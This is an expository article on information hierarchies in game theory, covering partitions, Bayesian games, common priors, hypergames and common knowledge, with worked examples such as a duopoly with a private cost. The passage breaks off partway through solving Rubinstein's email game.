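# Information hierarchies in games: how players are ranked by what they know about payoffs and about each other's actions

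## What does it mean for one player to know more than another?

An information hierarchy ranks the players in a game by how much they know. A game is any situation in which two or more decision-makers take actions that affect each other, such as firms setting prices, bidders at an auction, or a buyer and a seller of shares. Some players usually know more than others, as when only one bidder has surveyed an oil field, or when a company's director sells shares to strangers who have read only the published accounts. *Information Hierarchies* (Brooks, Frankel and Kamenica, 2022) defines the hierarchy as a partially ordered set, which means that some pairs of players may be unranked, as when a geologist knows the rock and an accountant knows the costs.

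### Players, payoffs and equilibrium

The description of a game starts with the players, the actions open to each of them, and each player's payoff, a number that measures how much she likes the outcome, which may depend on more than money. Bonanno (2015) describes a television show in which two contestants each secretly choose to split or steal a $100,000 prize. If both split, each gets half. If only one steals, she gets everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. A greedy contestant most prefers the outcome where she steals and the other splits. A fair-minded one may prefer the even split, in which case her payoffs rank the outcomes differently, though the rules and the sums of money are the same.

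Since the outcome depends on everyone's action, a player's best choice usually depends on what she expects the others to do. Her action is a best response to theirs if no other action would give her a higher payoff against them. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions, one for each player, in which every action is a best response to the rest, so no player can gain by changing only her own action. *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a simple example. Ann chooses up or down and Bob chooses left or right. Each gets 1 if they choose up and left, or down and right, and otherwise each gets 0. Both of the successful combinations are Nash equilibria, and the definition gives no way to choose between them.

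In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so their payoffs add up to zero. The standard example is matching pennies, in which Ann and Bob each show one face of a coin. Ann wins a dollar from Bob if the faces match, and Bob wins a dollar from Ann if they differ. Whichever faces they show, the loser would have won by showing the other face, so no pair of definite choices is an equilibrium. In equilibrium, each player chooses heads or tails at random with equal probability, because a player whose choice the opponent can predict will lose. Both players know the payoffs, so the only useful thing for either to learn is what the other does.

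### States and signals

In other games the payoffs are uncertain. A state is a full description of the uncertain facts that affect the payoffs, such as the value of a share. Before learning anything, a player assigns each state a prior probability. She then receives a signal, which is whatever she observes before choosing, and revises the prior into a posterior probability.

Suppose a share is worth $0, $10, $20 or $30, and Ann and Bob both initially think the four values are equally likely. Ann learns only whether the share is worth at least $20. Bob learns this too, and if the share is worth less than $20, he learns its exact value.

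| True value of the share | $0 | $10 | $20 | $30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values Ann cannot rule out | $0, $10 | $0, $10 | $20, $30 | $20, $30 |
| Values Bob cannot rule out | $0 | $10 | $20, $30 | $20, $30 |
| Ann's average estimate | $5 | $5 | $25 | $25 |
| Bob's average estimate | $0 | $10 | $25 | $25 |

Ann's signal sorts the four states into two groups, and Bob's sorts them into three. A sorting that puts every state in exactly one group is called a partition, and its groups are called cells. A player learns only which cell contains the true state. Her posterior for a state in that cell is the state's prior probability divided by the cell's prior probability, and her posterior for every state outside the cell is zero. If the share is worth $10, Ann's posterior for that value is 1/4 divided by 1/2, which is one half.

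Partitions also give "know" an exact meaning. In a lecture at MIT, Ball says that a player knows a fact if it holds in every state of her cell. When the share is worth $10, Ann knows that it is worth less than $20 but does not know that it is worth $10. Under this definition nobody can know something false, because the true state is always in the player's own cell. Bonanno distinguishes knowledge from certainty, which means assigning a probability of one. A player can be certain of something false if she gave the true state zero probability.

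Every cell of Bob's partition lies inside a cell of Ann's, so his signal is a refinement of hers and he can always work out what she has learned. Still, his estimate is not always better than hers, because when the share is worth $20 or $30, they have exactly the same beliefs about it. Bob knows more than Ann because of how their signals compare across all the states, even if their beliefs are the same in the state that occurs.

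Often neither signal refines the other. Ball uses the roll of a die, where one player learns whether the number is in the pair 1–2, 3–4 or 5–6 and a second player learns whether it is odd or even. After a roll of 3, the first player cannot rule out 4, and the second cannot rule out 1 or 5. They could identify the number by combining their signals, but each knows something the other does not, so a ranking by who observes what places neither above the other.

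A partition can represent a signal that is sometimes wrong. The usual method, described in Ohio State University's lecture notes *Bayesian Games*, is to enlarge the list of states to include the signal itself. Bonanno gives a medical example. Of 2,500 men in a certain age group, 100 have a chronic inflammation of the kidneys, and 85 of those 100 have lower-back pain. So do 540 of the 2,400 men without the inflammation, which makes pain a noisy signal of the disease. If each state records both whether a man has the inflammation and whether he has pain, there are four states, and a doctor who hears about the pain learns that her patient is in one of two. Those two states form a cell of her partition. The cell contains 625 men, 85 of whom have the disease, so a prior of 4% becomes a posterior of 13.6%.

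### Unknown payoffs and unseen moves

Economists distinguish incomplete information, where some player lacks information about the rules of the game, especially about somebody's payoffs, from imperfect information, where some player has to choose without having seen an earlier move. The terms are easy to mix up, and *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (Harsanyi, 1967), which founded the modern treatment of unknown payoffs, warns readers in a footnote not to confuse them.

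Bonanno gives everyday examples of incomplete and imperfect information. In the first, someone claims that you owe him money and threatens to sue. If he is tough, he will go to court when you refuse to pay, and if he is soft, he will drop the matter, since a lawsuit is costly for him as well. You can see everything he has done so far, but you do not know his payoffs, so your information is incomplete. In the second, a professor prints an exam on white and pink paper, so that neighbouring students appear to have different versions, and decides privately whether the questions differ. A student who has not prepared can hand in a blank sheet and get a C, or copy from a good neighbour and get an A if the questions are the same and an F if they are not. He knows how much he would like each grade, but he has not seen the professor's move, so his information is imperfect.

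A chess player sees the whole board and can safely assume that both sides prefer a win to a draw and a draw to a loss, so neither the opponent's past moves nor the payoffs are in doubt. A bidder in a sealed-bid auction for an oil field may know neither the value of the field nor the bids already submitted.

Partitions describe unseen moves as well as unknown payoffs. The student cannot tell whether he is at the point in the game that follows "same questions" or the one that follows "different questions". Game theorists group such points into an information set, which is to points in the game what a cell is to states. (Harsanyi's method, the subject of the next section, uses this similarity to treat unknown payoffs as the result of an unseen move by chance.) For the same reason, "simultaneous" in game theory describes what the players are assumed to know of each other's choices, as the Stanford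 Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, and has little to do with timing. Two people who seal their bids a week apart move simultaneously if neither sees the other's bid.

### Three senses of "knows more"

Brooks and colleagues begin by separating two things one might mean by saying that one person is more informed than another: that her information about the state is more accurate, or that she observes whatever the other observes and something else besides. Games add a further possibility, observability, which means that she sees the other's action before she chooses her own. Each can hold without the others:

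- More accurate information about the payoffs: Ann's survey of an oil field is right nine times in ten and Bob's separate survey six times in ten, neither reads the other's, and both submit sealed bids.
- Observing everything the other observes: Ann reads Bob's survey and also learns the surveyor's name, which has no bearing on the oil, and both submit sealed bids.
- Seeing the other's action: in matching pennies, where there is nothing to find out about the payoffs, Bob shows his coin before Ann shows hers.

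Suppose first that the surveys are separate and err independently, and that oil and no oil are equally likely beforehand. A favourable survey would raise Ann's probability of oil to 90% and Bob's only to 60%. Ann would therefore be better placed if each had to decide alone whether to drill. But Bob's survey contains information that Ann lacks. If her survey were favourable and she then learned that his was unfavourable, her probability of oil would fall from 90% to about 86%.

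If Ann has a copy of Bob's survey, she is in the opposite position. Her estimate of the field is exactly as good as his. Observing everything another player observes guarantees information at least as accurate, because Ann can always ignore the surveyor's name. She also knows what Bob has read and therefore how likely he thinks the oil is. An organisation that gives managers access to all their subordinates' information, one of the applications that Brooks and colleagues study, creates this kind of ranking on purpose.

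In matching pennies, seeing Bob's coin lets Ann win every time, although she learns nothing new about the payoffs. Knowledge of actions is harder to separate from knowledge of payoffs when the player who moves first has private information. If Bob must announce his bid for the oil field before Ann bids, she can infer something about his survey from his bid. How much she can infer depends on his bidding strategy, and he may choose his bid knowing that she will see it.

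### Belief hierarchies

The word "hierarchy" also has another meaning in the literature. A belief hierarchy is an infinite sequence of one player's beliefs. The first level is her beliefs about the state, the second is her beliefs about what the others believe about the state, the third is her beliefs about what they believe about other players' beliefs, and so on.

Harsanyi described such a tower of beliefs for two firms that compete on price without knowing each other's costs. The first firm's price depends on what its managers think the second firm's payoffs are, what they think the second firm's managers believe about the first firm's payoffs, and what they think those managers believe about the first firm's beliefs. Each level is a probability distribution over the possible beliefs one level down. The number of beliefs grows quickly with the number of players. With four players who know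 their own payoffs, each has to form beliefs about the payoffs of three others, and then about nine further beliefs, because each of those three has beliefs about three players' payoffs.

A player's rank in an information hierarchy does not depend on the height of her tower of beliefs, because every player's tower is endless. Suppose the share from the earlier example is worth $10. Ann gives $0 and $10 a probability of one half each, and at the next level she thinks Bob is equally likely to be sure of $0 or sure of $10. Bob is sure that the share is worth $10 and that Ann is evenly divided between the two values. He ranks above her, even though his beliefs are simpler than hers.

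Having more accurate information than another player and observing everything that player observes have different implications for the upper levels of these towers, which describe the players' beliefs about each other's beliefs. If Ann has the better of two separate surveys and it is favourable, she is 90% confident of oil but only 58% confident that Bob's survey is favourable. If she has a copy of his survey, she is certain of his estimate. Brooks and colleagues observe that describing how accurate each player's information is does not determine what the players believe about one another's beliefs, whereas describing their signals as partitions does.

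## How is a game with unequal knowledge written down and solved?

An endless hierarchy of beliefs about other players' beliefs is hard to calculate with, because a player's best choice can depend on every level. Harsanyi blamed this difficulty for the slow progress on games in which some players do not know all the rules, which game theory had hardly studied before the late 1960s. Robert Aumann had already shown how to define the upper levels rigorously, but a model built from them would still have been unwieldy. In papers published in 1967 and 1968, Harsanyi replaced the hierarchy with a single probability distribution.

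### Types and a move by chance

Harsanyi first reduced every kind of ignorance about the rules to ignorance about payoffs. A player may not know what a combination of actions will lead to, how much another player likes each outcome, or which actions another player can take. The first two are already uncertainties about payoffs. The third can be treated as one because a player who cannot take an action will behave just like one who can take it but would suffer an enormous loss by doing so.

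The next step was to gather everything a player privately knows into one label, her type. In Harsanyi's example of two firms competing on price, a firm's type includes its costs, its financial resources and whatever its managers have found out about the other firm. Because it includes this information about the other firm, a type describes beliefs as well as payoffs.

Harsanyi imagined that the game begins with a lottery that assigns every player a type. All the players know the joint probability distribution from which the types are drawn, but each player sees only her own type. The players therefore know all the rules of the game and lack only the other players' types. This turns a game of incomplete information into one of imperfect information, which game theorists already knew how to analyse.

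The lottery may be fictional, since a firm's managers may have known its costs from the day it opened. Reinhard Selten suggested a version to Harsanyi in which every type is a separate player. All the types choose actions, then a lottery picks one type of each original player to take part and collect a payoff. This version makes it easier to see why an analysis has to cover types that do not exist. Suppose a firm has low costs but its rival's managers do not know this. Their choice depends partly on what they think the firm would do if its costs were high, so the firm's own managers must consider that too.

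### The formal definition

A Bayesian game consists of:

- a list of players, with a set of actions for each;
- a set of possible states;
- a set of types for each player;
- for each type, a probability distribution over the states and the other players' types;
- for each player, a payoff that depends on the state and everyone's actions.

If the players have a common prior, each type's probabilities follow from it in the same way that a posterior follows from a prior and a cell. A strategy is a plan that names an action for every type of a player. With two players, the plans s₁ and s₂ form a Bayesian Nash equilibrium if, for every type t₁ of player 1, the action s₁(t₁) is the choice of a₁ that maximises

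$$\sum_{\theta,\,t_2} p_1(\theta,t_2\mid t_1)\;u_1\big(a_1,\,s_2(t_2),\,\theta\big)$$

and the same holds with the players' roles reversed. Here θ is the state, p₁ gives the probabilities that type t₁ assigns to the state and to player 2's type, and u₁ is player 1's payoff. The sum is therefore the average payoff that type t₁ expects from the action a₁ if player 2 follows her plan. In equilibrium, no type of either player can raise its own average by choosing differently.

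The definition assumes that the players understand the game they are in. Battigalli (2023), in *General Bayesian Games and Equilibrium*, states this as an informal assumption that the description of the game is common knowledge, or at least true and commonly believed.

### A duopoly with a private cost

Suppose two firms make the same product and choose their outputs simultaneously. The price is 12 minus their total output. Firm 1's unit cost is 3, and firm 2's is either 0 or 6, with equal probability. The state is firm 2's unit cost.

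If the firms produce q₁ and q₂, firm 1's profit is (12 − q₁ − q₂ − 3) × q₁, which is highest when q₁ = (9 − q₂)/2. If firm 1 is unsure of q₂, it should use the average of q₂ in the same formula, because its profit is linear in q₂.

**Neither firm knows the cost.** Firm 2's managers do best by acting on the average cost of 3, so the firms are in identical positions. Each produces 3, the price is 6, and each expects a profit of 9.

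**Only firm 2 knows the cost.** Firm 2 now has two types, whose outputs are q_L if the cost is low and q_H if it is high. The equilibrium has to satisfy three equations, one for each type in the game:

- q₁ = (9 − average of q_L and q_H)/2
- q_L = (12 − q₁)/2
- q_H = (6 − q₁)/2

The average of q_L and q_H is (9 − q₁)/2. Putting this into the first equation gives q₁ = 3, and then q_L = 4.5 and q_H = 1.5. Firm 2 earns 20.25 when its cost is low and 2.25 when it is high, an average of 11.25. Firm 1 earns 4.5 when firm 2's cost is low and 13.5 when it is high, an average of 9.

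**Both firms know the cost.** Each cost now gives a separate game with no uncertainty. If the cost is 0, firm 1 produces 2 and earns 4, while firm 2 produces 5 and earns 25. If the cost is 6, firm 1 produces 4 and earns 16, while firm 2 produces 1 and earns 1. On average, firm 1 earns 10 and firm 2 earns 13.

| Who knows firm 2's cost | Firm 1's output if the cost is 0 / 6 | Firm 2's output if the cost is 0 / 6 | Price if the cost is 0 / 6 | Firm 1's expected profit | Firm 2's expected profit |
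|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither firm | 3 / 3 | 3 / 3 | 6 / 6 | 9 | 9 |
| Firm 2 only | 3 / 3 | 4.5 / 1.5 | 4.5 / 7.5 | 9 | 11.25 |
| Both firms | 2 / 4 | 5 / 1 | 5 / 7 | 10 | 13 |

Firm 2 gains 2.25 from learning its own cost, because it can produce more when production is cheap and less when it is expensive. It gains another 1.75 when firm 1 learns the cost too. Firm 2 therefore earns more when both firms know the cost, even though it ranks above firm 1 only when it alone knows.

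Telling firm 1 helps firm 2 because firm 1 then cuts its output by one unit when firm 2's cost is low and raises it by one unit when the cost is high. The cut raises the price by 1 when firm 2 has 4.5 units to sell, so firm 2 gains 4.5, plus another 0.25 by expanding to 5 units. The increase lowers the price by 1 when firm 2 has only 1.5 units to sell, so firm 2 loses 1.5 but recovers 0.25 by shrinking to 1 unit. Firm 2 therefore gains 4.75 half the time and loses 1.25 the other half.

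This calculation applies before firm 2's managers learn their firm's cost. If they learn that it is 6, they would prefer firm 1's managers not to know, since firm 2 earns 2.25 when firm 1's managers don't know the cost and 1 when they do. A firm therefore gets the gain of 1.75 by committing in advance to reveal its cost, whatever it turns out to be.

### The tower of beliefs behind the example

The solution did not use beliefs about beliefs, but the three types imply an infinite hierarchy of them for each firm. Suppose the cost is 0 and only firm 2's managers know this.

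| Order | Firm 1's managers | Firm 2's managers |
|---|---|---|
| First | Think 0 and 6 equally likely | Are certain that the cost is 0 |
| Second | Think it equally likely that the cost is 0 and firm 2's managers are certain of 0, or that it is 6 and they are certain of 6 | Are certain that firm 1's managers think 0 and 6 equally likely |
| Third | Are certain that firm 2's managers are certain that firm 1's managers think 0 and 6 equally likely | Are certain that firm 1's managers hold the second-order belief in this table |

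The tower continues forever in this way without adding new uncertainty. If the cost were 6, firm 1's entries would all be the same, and firm 2's would differ only at the first order. Lipman (2003), in *Finite Order Implications of Common Priors*, gives the general method. At a given state, each player's cell determines her beliefs about the payoffs. What the other players believe in each state of that cell gives her second-order beliefs, and repeating this step gives the higher orders.

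Higher-order beliefs can affect what the firms do. Suppose there is an even chance that firm 1's managers have seen firm 2's accounts, and firm 2's managers cannot tell whether they have. Firm 1 then has three types: one that has seen a cost of 0, one that has seen a cost of 6, and one that has seen nothing. Solving the five equations gives an output of 3 for the type that has seen nothing, as before. But the low-cost firm 2 produces about 4.71 instead of 4.5, and the high-cost firm 2 about 1.29 instead of 1.5. If firm 1's managers have seen nothing, everyone's beliefs about the cost are the same as in the original game, and firm 2's output changes only because its managers have different beliefs about what firm 1's managers believe.

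### The universal type space

Every list of types produces towers of beliefs, but Harsanyi's papers of 1967 and 1968 did not settle whether every reasonable tower could come from some list of types. If not, the method would rule out some reasonable beliefs merely because of how the modeller wrote the game down.

Mertens and Zamir (1985), in *Formulation of Bayesian analysis for games with incomplete information*, settled the matter by starting from the players' hierarchies of beliefs. In a two-player game, each belief above the first order is a joint belief about the state and the other player's lower-order beliefs.

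A tower is coherent if its levels agree. In the duopoly, the first-order belief of firm 1's managers gives a cost of 0 a 50% probability, and their second-order belief implies the same probability. If it implied 90%, the two beliefs would contradict each other. Coherence also requires a player to be certain that the other player's tower is coherent, certain that the other is certain of this, and so on.

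Mertens and Zamir proved that a coherent tower is equivalent to one probability distribution over the states and the other player's coherent towers. In Harsanyi's method, each type comes with a probability distribution over the states and the other player's types. So the tower can itself be the type, and no further level is needed to describe what players believe about each other's towers. Game theorists call the set of all coherent towers the universal type space. This space is very large, but Mertens and Zamir also showed that a game with a finite number of states can approximate any game that uses it.

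Modellers usually choose a much smaller list of types, and their choice can affect the predictions. Kojevnikov and Song point out in *Existence of Bayesian Equilibria in Incomplete Information Games without Common Priors* (2025) that two type spaces can produce the same towers of beliefs but have different equilibria. This can happen because types may carry extra information, such as the results of correlated coin tosses, that players can use to coordinate but not to learn about the payoffs. In 2007, Eddie Dekel, Drew Fudenberg and Stephen Morris addressed this problem with interim correlated rationalizability, a solution method whose predictions depend only on the towers.

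Another objection is psychological. The standard framework treats players as if they could reason to infinite depth, as Kets (2014) observes in *Finite Depth of Reasoning and Equilibrium Play in Games with Incomplete Information*. Kets extends Harsanyi's types to include players who stop reasoning after a finite number of levels.

### The dispute over the common prior

Coherence concerns one player's beliefs, whereas a common prior requires the beliefs of different players to fit together. Harsanyi called players' beliefs consistent if they could all come from a single distribution, and recognised that this is not always possible.

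In the duopoly where only firm 2's managers know the cost, their prior belief about it doesn't affect output. If the cost is low, they produce 4.5 units no matter how likely they once thought a low cost was. But their prior does affect whether they would agree in advance to share their information. Firm 2's managers would expect sharing to lower their firm's profit if they thought a low cost less than about 21% likely while firm 1's managers thought it 50% likely.

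The main argument for a common prior is that people who have seen the same evidence should hold the same beliefs, so any difference in their beliefs should come from what each has seen. This is convincing for a known random process, such as dealing cards. Harsanyi extended it to social life by treating the prior as the view of an outside observer who has all the information the players share and none of their private information. A common prior also makes disagreement informative. The blog post *Rationality Requires Common Priors* notes that different priors can easily lead to disagreement, so disagreement between people with the same prior needs some other explanation.

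Economists also assume a common prior because it is convenient. Kojevnikov and Song list several founding results in economics that rely on one, as do most proofs that equilibria exist. Some economists fear that without a common prior, a modeller could explain any behaviour by choosing suitable priors. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* disputes this and argues that games in which players have different priors still have structure to study.

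Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, questions why economists let people differ in their tastes but not in their priors. The standard theory of rational choice derives both tastes and priors from a person's own decisions, and gives no reason to treat priors as less personal than tastes.

Gul (1998), in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, makes a more radical objection. In a card game, there is a time before the players look at their hands, and one can ask what they believed then. If the states are only a device for describing towers of beliefs, there was no such time, so a claim about what the players believed before receiving their signals has no clear meaning. Battigalli notes that the difference is easy to overlook because the mathematics of a Bayesian game is the same in both cases.

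Bonanno and Nehring (1996), in *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption under Incomplete Information*, reply that the assumption can be restated as a condition on the players' present beliefs. The condition is, roughly, that players cannot "agree to disagree" about anything. If two players' beliefs about something are common knowledge, those beliefs must be the same. Bonanno and Nehring illustrate this with an example from Gul. Ann knows whether it is raining. Bob does not, and his probability of rain is either 0.4 or 0.5. Whether or not it is raining, Ann thinks these two figures are equally likely.

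No common prior fits these beliefs. In a prior that matched Ann's beliefs, Bob's two possible opinions would be equally likely in rain and equally likely in dry weather, so the odds of rain would be the same whichever opinion he held. But his two opinions imply different odds of rain, 2 to 3 and 1 to 1.

There is no ordinary event, such as rain, about which Ann and Bob openly disagree. Bonanno and Nehring find the disagreement by considering a ticket that pays the following amounts:

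| | Bob's probability of rain is 0.4 | Bob's probability of rain is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0 | 0.22 |
| Dry | 0.20 | 0.02 |

Ann values the ticket at 0.11 whether or not it is raining, and Bob values it at 0.12 whichever opinion he holds. Both valuations are common knowledge, so they agree to disagree about its value. Bonanno and Nehring prove that, for two people, ruling out all such disagreements is equivalent to a weak form of the common prior assumption. Many results about equilibrium need a stronger form, which also requires that the players' beliefs contain no errors and that the players commonly believe their beliefs contain none.

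This answers Gul's charge that the assumption is meaningless, but the condition is hard to check. Lipman considers an asset worth either 1 or 2. One player thinks the lower value has a probability of 2/3, the other thinks 1/3, and both figures are common knowledge, so the players cannot share a prior. But it is possible to imitate their beliefs about the asset with a common prior over four equally likely states:

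| State | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the asset | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| States player 1 cannot rule out | A, B, C | A, B, C | A, B, C | D |
| States player 2 cannot rule out | A, C, D | B | A, C, D | A, C, D |

In state A, player 1 gives the lower value a probability of 2/3 and player 2 gives it 1/3, as required. The imitation fails at the second order because player 1 gives state B a probability of 1/3, and in that state player 2 is certain of the lower value. Lipman shows that adding more states can move the first discrepancy to an arbitrarily high level but never removes it. In models with finitely many states, the only restriction that a common prior places on any finite number of levels is that the players agree about which states have zero probability.

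So if a prediction depends on only a few levels of belief, assuming a common prior adds little beyond that agreement. Any further effect of the assumption depends on the whole infinite hierarchy of beliefs, and no finite series of questions to the players could confirm that they share a common prior.

Bayesian Nash equilibrium does not require a common prior, since each type uses only its own probabilities to work out its best action. When the sets of states, types and actions are all finite, an equilibrium always exists, even if the priors differ. With larger type spaces, an equilibrium may not exist. Kojevnikov and Song cite a game with finitely many actions, constructed by Amanda Friedenberg and Martin Meier, that has no equilibrium on the universal type space. They prove that equilibria exist in a wide class of games if there is a probability distribution under which the state and the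 players' types are all independent, and every type gives zero probability to any event that has zero probability under that distribution.

### When players perceive different games

Players may disagree about which moves are available, as well as about probabilities. In *A Survey on Hypergame Theory*, Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis (2025) describe a game of rock-paper-scissors in which one player does not recognise scissors as an available move. We will call him Bob and his opponent Ann. A Bayesian game could represent Bob as a type who is certain that scissors carries an enormous penalty, but such a type has considered and rejected a move that Bob has never thought of.

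A hypergame gives each player a separate game, containing the players, actions and preferences she perceives. At the first level, no player realises that the games differ. At the second level, at least one player does, and can reason about the game another player perceives.

One substitute for ordinary equilibrium is the hypergame Nash equilibrium, a combination of actions that is a Nash equilibrium in every player's own game. Such a combination may not exist. Under the usual scoring, the only equilibrium of Ann's game is for both players to choose each of the three moves with probability one third. In Bob's game, the only equilibrium is for both to play paper, which beats rock and draws with itself. No combination is an equilibrium in both games, so the concept gives no prediction here.

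Subjective rationalizability requires only that each player choose the best action given the game she perceives and what she knows about the other player's perceptions. *Dynamic Coalition Structure Detection in Natural Language-based Interactions* (2025) applies this concept to the board game Diplomacy, where players may be unaware of private messages between their rivals. In rock-paper-scissors, if Ann realises that Bob sees only rock and paper, she can expect him to play paper and win by playing scissors. Both players choose sensibly in the games they perceive, but Bob loses to a move he did not know existed, which hypergame theorists call strategic surprise.

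The duopoly shows how being mistaken differs from being uncertain. Suppose firm 1's managers are certain that firm 2's cost is 3 and that everyone knows this. Firm 2's managers know that the cost is really 0, and they know what firm 1's managers think. Firm 1 produces 3 and firm 2 produces 4.5, as in the Bayesian game with a cost of 0, and firm 1 earns 4.5. Firm 1's managers were certain they would earn 9, whereas in the Bayesian game they gave the actual result a probability of one half.

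## What is common knowledge, and what changes when it is almost but not quite there?

A Bayesian game usually assumes that the players have common knowledge of the game itself, even when they have different information. A fact is mutual knowledge if everyone knows it. It is common knowledge if everyone also knows that everyone knows it, everyone knows that too, and so on without end. If two colleagues each hear privately that their office will close, they have mutual knowledge of the closure, but neither knows that the other has heard. If their manager then tells them together, the closure becomes common knowledge.

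### Finding common knowledge from partitions

Nobody can check an endless chain of who knows what one step at a time, so Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, replaced the chain with a calculation on the players' partitions. Suppose a share is worth a whole number of dollars from 1 to 7, and Ann and Bob read different reports about it.

| True value of the share | $1 | $2 | $3 | $4 | $5 | $6 | $7 |
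|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values Ann cannot rule out | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 3, 4 | 3, 4 | 5 | 6, 7 | 6, 7 |
| Values Bob cannot rule out | 1 | 2, 3 | 2, 3 | 4, 5 | 4, 5 | 6, 7 | 6, 7 |

Consider the claim that the share is worth at most $4. If it is worth exactly $4, Ann knows that the claim is true but Bob does not, because he cannot rule out $5. Each further level of knowledge removes another value:

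| Claim | Values for which it is true |
|---|---|
| The share is worth at most $4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Both know this | 1, 2, 3 |
| Both know that both know it | 1, 2 |
| Both know that both know that both know it | 1 |
| The same with one more level | None |

If the share is worth $1, Ann and Bob have three levels of mutual knowledge of the claim but not a fourth. Ann cannot rule out $2. If the value were $2, Bob could not rule out $3. If it were $3, Ann could not rule out $4. If it were $4, Bob could not rule out $5, and at $5 the claim is false.

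Aumann calls a state reachable if a chain of this kind leads to it from the true state. An event is common knowledge exactly when it holds in every reachable state. In the example, chains connect any two values from $1 to $5, but none leads from that range to $6 or $7. The groups $1–$5 and $6–$7 form the finest common coarsening of the two partitions, which is the most detailed partition that doesn't split any cell of either player's partition. Ann and Bob therefore have common knowledge of which group contains the value, but of nothing more precise.

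This calculation assumes that the players know each other's partitions. Aumann argued that this assumption does not make the model less general, because a full description of a state includes what each person learns in it. If Ann is unsure which report Bob has read, the modeller can add a separate state for each report he might have read.

### What a public announcement adds

A public announcement can change what people do even when it tells them a fact they all already know. The usual example is the dirty-faces puzzle. *Cognitive Hierarchies in Multi-Stage Games of Incomplete Information* (Lin, 2025) traces it to a 1953 puzzle by J. E. Littlewood about three ladies laughing at each other in a railway carriage.

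In the two-player version, Ann and Bob can see each other's faces but not their own. In each period, each player simultaneously waits or claims that their own face is dirty, and then they see each other's choice. A correct claim earns a reward and a false one a penalty, so each player should claim only after working out that their own face is dirty.

Suppose both faces are dirty. Each player sees a dirty face, so both know there is at least one. But Ann does not know that Bob knows this. If her own face were clean, he would see a clean face and could not rule out that both were clean. Without an announcement, neither player would ever have grounds to claim that their own face is dirty.

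Now someone announces in front of both that at least one face is dirty. If Ann's face were clean, Bob would conclude that his was dirty and claim in the first period. When he waits, Ann learns that her face is dirty. Bob learns from her waiting that his is dirty too, and both claim in the second period.

With three dirty faces, each player sees two others and can work out that everybody sees at least one, so the players have two levels of mutual knowledge before the announcement. With *n* dirty faces they have *n* − 1 levels, the announcement adds all the higher ones, and everyone with a dirty face claims in period *n*. But the players need to trust each other's reasoning as well as the announcement, since Ann learns nothing from Bob's waiting if he would have waited whatever he saw.

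### The agreement theorem

Aumann used his definition to prove that two people with the same prior cannot agree to disagree. If their posteriors for some event are common knowledge, those posteriors must be equal, even if they rest on different information. Bonanno and Nehring later used the impossibility of agreeing to disagree to restate the common prior assumption.

The proof is short. Let A be the event, and let P be the cell of the finest common coarsening that contains the true state. P is made up of whole cells of Ann's partition, P₁, P₂ and so on. Because her posterior is common knowledge, it must be the same number, q, in every one of these cells. Adding them up gives

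$$\Pr(A\cap P)=\sum_j \Pr(A\cap P_j)=\sum_j q\,\Pr(P_j)=q\,\Pr(P)$$

so q is the probability that someone who knew only P would give to A. The same argument applies to Bob's cells, so his posterior is that number too.

Mutual knowledge of the posteriors is not enough. Aumann's counterexample has four equally likely states and an event that occurs in α and δ:

| State | α | β | γ | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
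| States Ann cannot rule out | α, β | α, β | γ, δ | γ, δ |
| States Bob cannot rule out | α, β, γ | α, β, γ | α, β, γ | δ |
| Ann's probability of the event | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Bob's probability of the event | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

If the true state is α, Ann and Bob know each other's probabilities, and they disagree. But Bob cannot rule out state γ, in which Ann would think his probability might be 1, so he does not know that she knows his probability.

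The disagreement ends if they announce their probabilities repeatedly. Bob's "one third" publicly rules out δ. If the state were γ, Ann would then know that the event had not occurred and would say "zero". She says "one half" again, so Bob rules out γ and moves to one half too. John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis proved in 1982 that such exchanges end in agreement after finitely many rounds if the partitions are finite.

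Two people can agree without having pooled what they know. Suppose Ann sees how one fair coin landed, Bob sees how another landed, and each has to give the probability that the coins match. Both say one half, and they learn nothing by repeating their answers, although together they have enough information to know whether the coins match.

Aumann acknowledged that people who respect each other's opinions often still disagree strongly. Such disagreements could be evidence against a common prior, but he did not think they were conclusive, because each person may suspect the other of systematic errors in reasoning. The agreement theorem is closely related to the no-trade theorem, under which differences in information alone give people no reason to trade.

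### The email game

Rubinstein (1989) showed in *The Electronic Mail Game* that the effect of many levels of mutual knowledge may not be close to that of common knowledge. The version of the game here uses the payoffs from *Uncertain rationality, depth of reasoning and robustness in games with incomplete information* (Germano, Weinstein and Zuazo-Garin, 2020).

Ann and Bob command two armies and must each decide whether to attack. Conditions are good or bad with equal probability. A commander who holds back gets 0, and one who attacks gets the following:

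| | The other attacks | The other holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Good conditions | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| Bad conditions | −0.4 | −1.4 |

If it is common knowledge that conditions are good, the game has an equilibrium in which both commanders attack and another in which both hold back. Attacking is worthwhile for a commander who thinks there is at least a 60% chance that the other will attack.

Only Ann observes the conditions. If they are good, her computer automatically emails Bob's, which confirms receipt. Ann's computer then confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 50% chance of getting lost, and the exchange stops when one is lost. The commanders then choose, each knowing only how many messages their own computer has sent.

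| Messages sent in total | Conditions | Probability | Totals Ann cannot rule out | Totals Bob cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Bad | 1/2 | 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | Good | 1/4 | 1, 2 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | Good | 1/8 | 1, 2 | 2, 3 |
| 3 | Good | 1/16 | 3, 4 | 2, 3 |
| 4 | Good | 1/32 | 3, 4 | 4, 5 |

The pattern continues without end. Whenever a commander cannot tell two totals apart, the lower one is twice as likely, so it has a probability of 2/3. The game can then be solved one step at a time:

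1. If conditions are bad, Ann knows it and holds back, since attacking would lose at least 0.4.
2. If Bob has received nothing, he thinks it 2/3 likely that conditions are bad and Ann is holding back. Even if she would attack in the other case, attacking would give him an average of 2/3 × (−1.4) + 1/3 × 0.4 = −0.8. He holds back.
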